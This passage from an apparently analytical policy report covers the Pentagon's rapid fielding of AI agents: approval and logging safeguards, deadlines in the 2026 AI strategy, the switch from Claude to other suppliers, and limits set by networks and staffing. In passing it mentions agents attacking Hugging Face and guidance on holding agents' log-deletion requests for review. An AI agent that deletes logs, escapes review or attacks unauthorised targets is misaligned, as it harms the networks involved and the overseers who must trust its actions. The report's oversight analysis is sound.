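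Where approval before an action is still necessary, it works best for a small number of serious decisions. The reviewer needs time, evidence that the agent did not select, and the freedom to refuse, and the action must wait for the reviewer's answer. Army Cyber Command's governance board could use these conditions to decide which tasks need human approval. The command could also test how well approval works by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the real requests and counting how many of the imitations reviewers refuse. If reviewers refused only 13.6 percent, the command could not rely on their approval to stop dangerous actions.

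Logs help people find mistakes and stop them from recurring, but only if someone reads the logs in time, and they cannot prevent the first mistake. According to TechInformed, the five-country guidance on agents recommends recording every tool call and every change of identity or privileges, cross-checking agents' reports with several independent monitoring systems, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

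The military's last safeguard is that a commander answers for the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to CSET. Commanders who expect to answer for an agent's mistakes have a strong reason to limit its access and provide enough reviewers. That incentive is weaker if the blame falls on the last person to approve an action. After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

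## How fast agents are being fielded

Since January 2026, the officials who decide how much freedom an agent gets have been working under written orders to hurry.

### What the Pentagon ordered

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the companies would help the Pentagon develop AI workflows for important national security missions. The Pentagon wanted agents to carry out some of these workflows.

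The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, a Department of War memo, set deadlines for fielding AI. It named seven priority AI projects, called Pace-Setting Projects, which include GenAI.mil and Agent Network. Each had to be demonstrated for the first time with its intended users within six months, by July 9. The Pentagon's AI office had to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute.

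The AI office also gained the power to release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refused a data request from the AI office had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, the technology chief. These powers may matter more for agents than the deadlines, because CSET researchers who studied air planning expected getting access to data to be harder than writing the software.

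Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. Delay does carry risks, since an automated attack could spread through a network while its defenders were still testing their agents. But Hegseth ranked these risks the same way for every project. Staff lose some hours if a tool that summarizes cables arrives three months late, but an agent that wrongly disconnects computers could cut off a unit in combat. He also wrote the memo six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when he had less evidence of what imperfect alignment can do.

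Under the memo, project leaders must report every month on how quickly they deploy their systems and how quickly those systems work. They do not have to report an error rate. Later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. In *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the basic issue was how confident he could be that a system's results were "useful and accurate." The strategy did not discuss that issue.

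### Orders and results

In this table, "in daily use" means that people use the system for real work, not that an agent acts without them.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Scale AI wins the Thunderforge planning contract | Contracted |
| July 2025 | Four AI companies agree to develop workflows | Contracted |
| July–September 2025 | Air Force battle managers try planning tools in two experiments | Tested |
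| December 9, 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini | In daily use |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth signs the AI strategy | Announced |
| January 2026 | Scale AI describes Thunderforge trials at two commands | Tested |
| March 10, 2026 | Staff begin building agents on GenAI.mil | In daily use |
| May 1, 2026 | Eight companies agree to supply classified networks | Contracted |
| June 25, 2026 | The department presents Agent Network | Announced |
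| August 2026 | Eubank describes agents that search the Army's network every day | In daily use, by his account |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | In daily use |
| October 2026 | Two companies win Project Griffin awards for network defense | Contracted |
| October 2026 | Organizers pick a company for ECHOTRIBBLE, without a contract | Announced |
| By October 5, 2026 | Other models replace Claude on classified networks | In daily use |
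| December 2026 | Cyber Command's request for more AI money awaits Congress | Announced |

Agents spread fastest where the department had already approved a platform. Staff built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks with Agent Designer, which was added to GenAI.mil. Thunderforge, which needs data and simulations from many organizations, was still a pilot 21 months after its contract, according to the best public evidence.

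The department announced Agent Network two weeks before the deadline for a demonstration and 167 days after the strategy. But the announcement described testing that had yet to happen, so it is not evidence that any commander had used the system. Project Griffin is better evidence that the Army can move quickly, since it went from an exercise in April to contracts in October, although those contracts are for prototypes.

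Other orders took longer to carry out. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to offer leading models "at all classification levels," but the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that arrived in August, 265 days after officials had promised them, are cleared only for unclassified work. The delay suggests that the department's 30-day target for updating models is ambitious, but it does not prove that the department is missing the target, because adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model that is already on the site.

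Thirty days is also a short time to test an agent. Army Cyber Command took about 45 days to create and train its first agents. If retraining them on a new model took as long, and suppliers released new models monthly, the next model would arrive before retraining on the last one was finished. The command avoids frontier models, so it may not face this problem, but an office that followed the 30-day rule would have to automate much of its testing or test less.

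### Three different speeds

The number of agents has grown fastest, partly because people can build them on GenAI.mil without asking permission. It is also the easiest figure to inflate. Hegseth's funding rule rewards use, so managers have a reason to encourage people to build and open agents even when the work doesn't need them.

The range of things agents are allowed to change has grown much more slowly. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said in September 2026 that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official said, "I can't build agents. I can't have GenAI.mil inside my inbox." Sailors in Hawaii had been learning to build agents on GenAI.mil in July, so the official probably meant agents that work inside other programs. Those agents need an API, which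 lets one program call another, and the official said GenAI.mil did not offer one.

This is one person's estimate, and home computers lack the security controls that slow down government ones. But it fits the launch announcements, which describe agents that read documents and draft text. The Army's plans for IRON and ECHOTRIBBLE are much more ambitious, but neither was in operational use by the fall.

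The department is also planning to give AI more influence over who can read its documents. On October 5 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small trial of ACME, an Air Force system that helps classify information, to be held within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which several hundred officials now make. The public description does not establish that ACME is an agent, but a wrong label could make a secret document available to thousands of people and to any agents working under their accounts.

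The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the system mislabeled 1 percent of them, 1.4 million pages would have the wrong classification. People misclassify pages too, and Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could help correct those mistakes. He also warned that automation could make new mistakes faster, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from several documents that are harmless on their own.

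AI models have improved quickly over this period. METR, which evaluates them, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Scale AI won the Thunderforge contract. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

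A 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person 27 hours is far too low for a commander to leave an agent alone to make most changes to a live network. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model with that success rate would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less. In March 2025, the same calculation would have given less than a minute. Real failures are not spread so evenly, but the example shows how a model can improve greatly and still be reliable only on short jobs. METR's tasks also have answers that someone can check, unlike a judgment about what an enemy intends.

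The department could expand agents' permissions quickly because models can already do more than they are allowed to do. Once an agent has the necessary credentials and tools, an official can change in an afternoon which actions it may take without approval. Permissions could stay the same for a year and then increase sharply after one decision, especially in a war, so their slow growth so far is weak evidence of how fast they will grow next.

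### Replacing Claude on classified networks

In 2026 the department had to replace Anthropic, an important AI supplier, which tested how easily it can switch. The department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). A written order on March 6 required the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

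US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the federal ban, according to a CBS News report cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). Replacing Claude took time, even though OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American.

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 1 press release, named eight suppliers: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret, and the higher Impact Level 7. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the department gained fewer than eight new sources of leading models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said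 it was unclear how the department would use the new tools.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago." By October 5 the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

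The full change therefore took up to 213 days from the March order, about a month longer than planned. That is fast for a department that can take two years to authorize a system, but slow for the AI industry, where time horizons nearly quadruple in seven months at the pace METR reported. If a supplier fell behind or withdrew its models, the department could take seven months to switch to a better supplier.

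It is harder to judge whether the replacements work as well. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both have reasons to be positive, since Michael's department was defending the ban in court and Palantir runs Maven for the department. Neither gave test results, and comparing errors on the same intelligence reports before and after the switch would be more useful than either statement.

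The next switch should be easier because several companies now supply the classified networks, but switching could become harder again as units come to depend on agents. When the department replaces the model in a chat assistant, it mainly has to check the new model's answers. With an agent, it also has to check which tools the model requests, in what order, and what it does when one fails. Hegseth ordered program managers to buy systems with replaceable parts, but the department would have to do this testing even if the new model connected perfectly.

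*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the department also asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates." Low refusal rates make sense when a soldier has a legitimate question about explosives, but they may be less desirable in an agent that can act. In Anthropic's security tests, one Claude model stopped attacking because it concluded that its target was real, and a model trained to refuse as little as possible might have continued.

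The dispute could affect other suppliers. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold one of the department's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). A lower court's ruling against the other designation still stands. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use models "trapped in amber." Every AI company shapes its models through training, and a rule that brings in new models within 30 days makes the department more dependent on those companies' training decisions. Seventeen former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*,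 2026). The ruling may lead some companies to agree to the Pentagon's terms more quickly and others to decide not to sell to it.

### What still slows agents down

**Security approval** has eased the most. Staff who build agents on GenAI.mil do not need a separate authorization for each one, and Hegseth told offices to accept one another's authorizations more readily. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on AI-assisted software took effect on September 8. But approval of a model does not determine which systems it may connect to, and an agent that needs accounts on several old systems still needs approval from the people responsible for each.

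**Legal limits** have eased less. Hegseth's board can waive the department's own rules but not acts of Congress, so the laws on authorizing and reporting cyber operations still apply. The board might be able to waive reviews under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, but Hegseth's memo does not mention it. Only Congress can provide the money Cyber Command wants. The department has had more success with suppliers' contract terms, replacing Anthropic with companies that agreed to "lawful operational use." But OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its agreement after public and internal criticism, according to Scientific American.

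Officials have only begun to deal with the lack of training. In November Mark Gorak, who works on the cyber workforce in the chief information officer's office, said that AI would become a required part of training for every cybersecurity role. He also said the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*), a much broader group than the 61,000 people GAO counted in cyber organizations. Agents could do some of the missing people's work, but the shortage also leaves fewer people who can tell when an agent is wrong.

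**Computing power and token costs** may limit agents more as models improve. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, token use grows faster than the number of steps. If a 50-step log search uses about 2.5 million tokens, a 200-step search would use about 40 million, or 16 times as many for four times the steps. Developers can shorten the conversation, but that may remove something the agent needs. Hegseth promised substantial investment in computing, including standards for new secure data centers. Eight months later, Stanley was still worried about capacity.

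The department's old networks have improved least, and they matter most for agents that make changes. In September Lieutenant General Stanton, who is responsible for defending those networks, said the military had put off maintaining them for three decades. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), a DefenseScoop report on his speech, quotes his condition for using agents there: "if you don't know what the agent's doing, you're not unleashing an agent." He gave the example of an infantryman under fire whose radio connection depends on a setting that an agent changes. He called that risk unacceptable, although Hegseth had told the department that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

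Stanton does not oppose automation. He said AI lets attackers combine minor flaws into serious attacks, and that the number of previously unknown flaws had risen tenfold. But he wants operators to understand what an agent's changes will do before it makes them, and suggested testing the changes on a *digital twin*, a software copy of the network. This would help if the copy were accurate, but where nobody has recorded which systems depend on a server, the copy would probably omit those dependencies too, and the test would miss the failures that worry Stanton.
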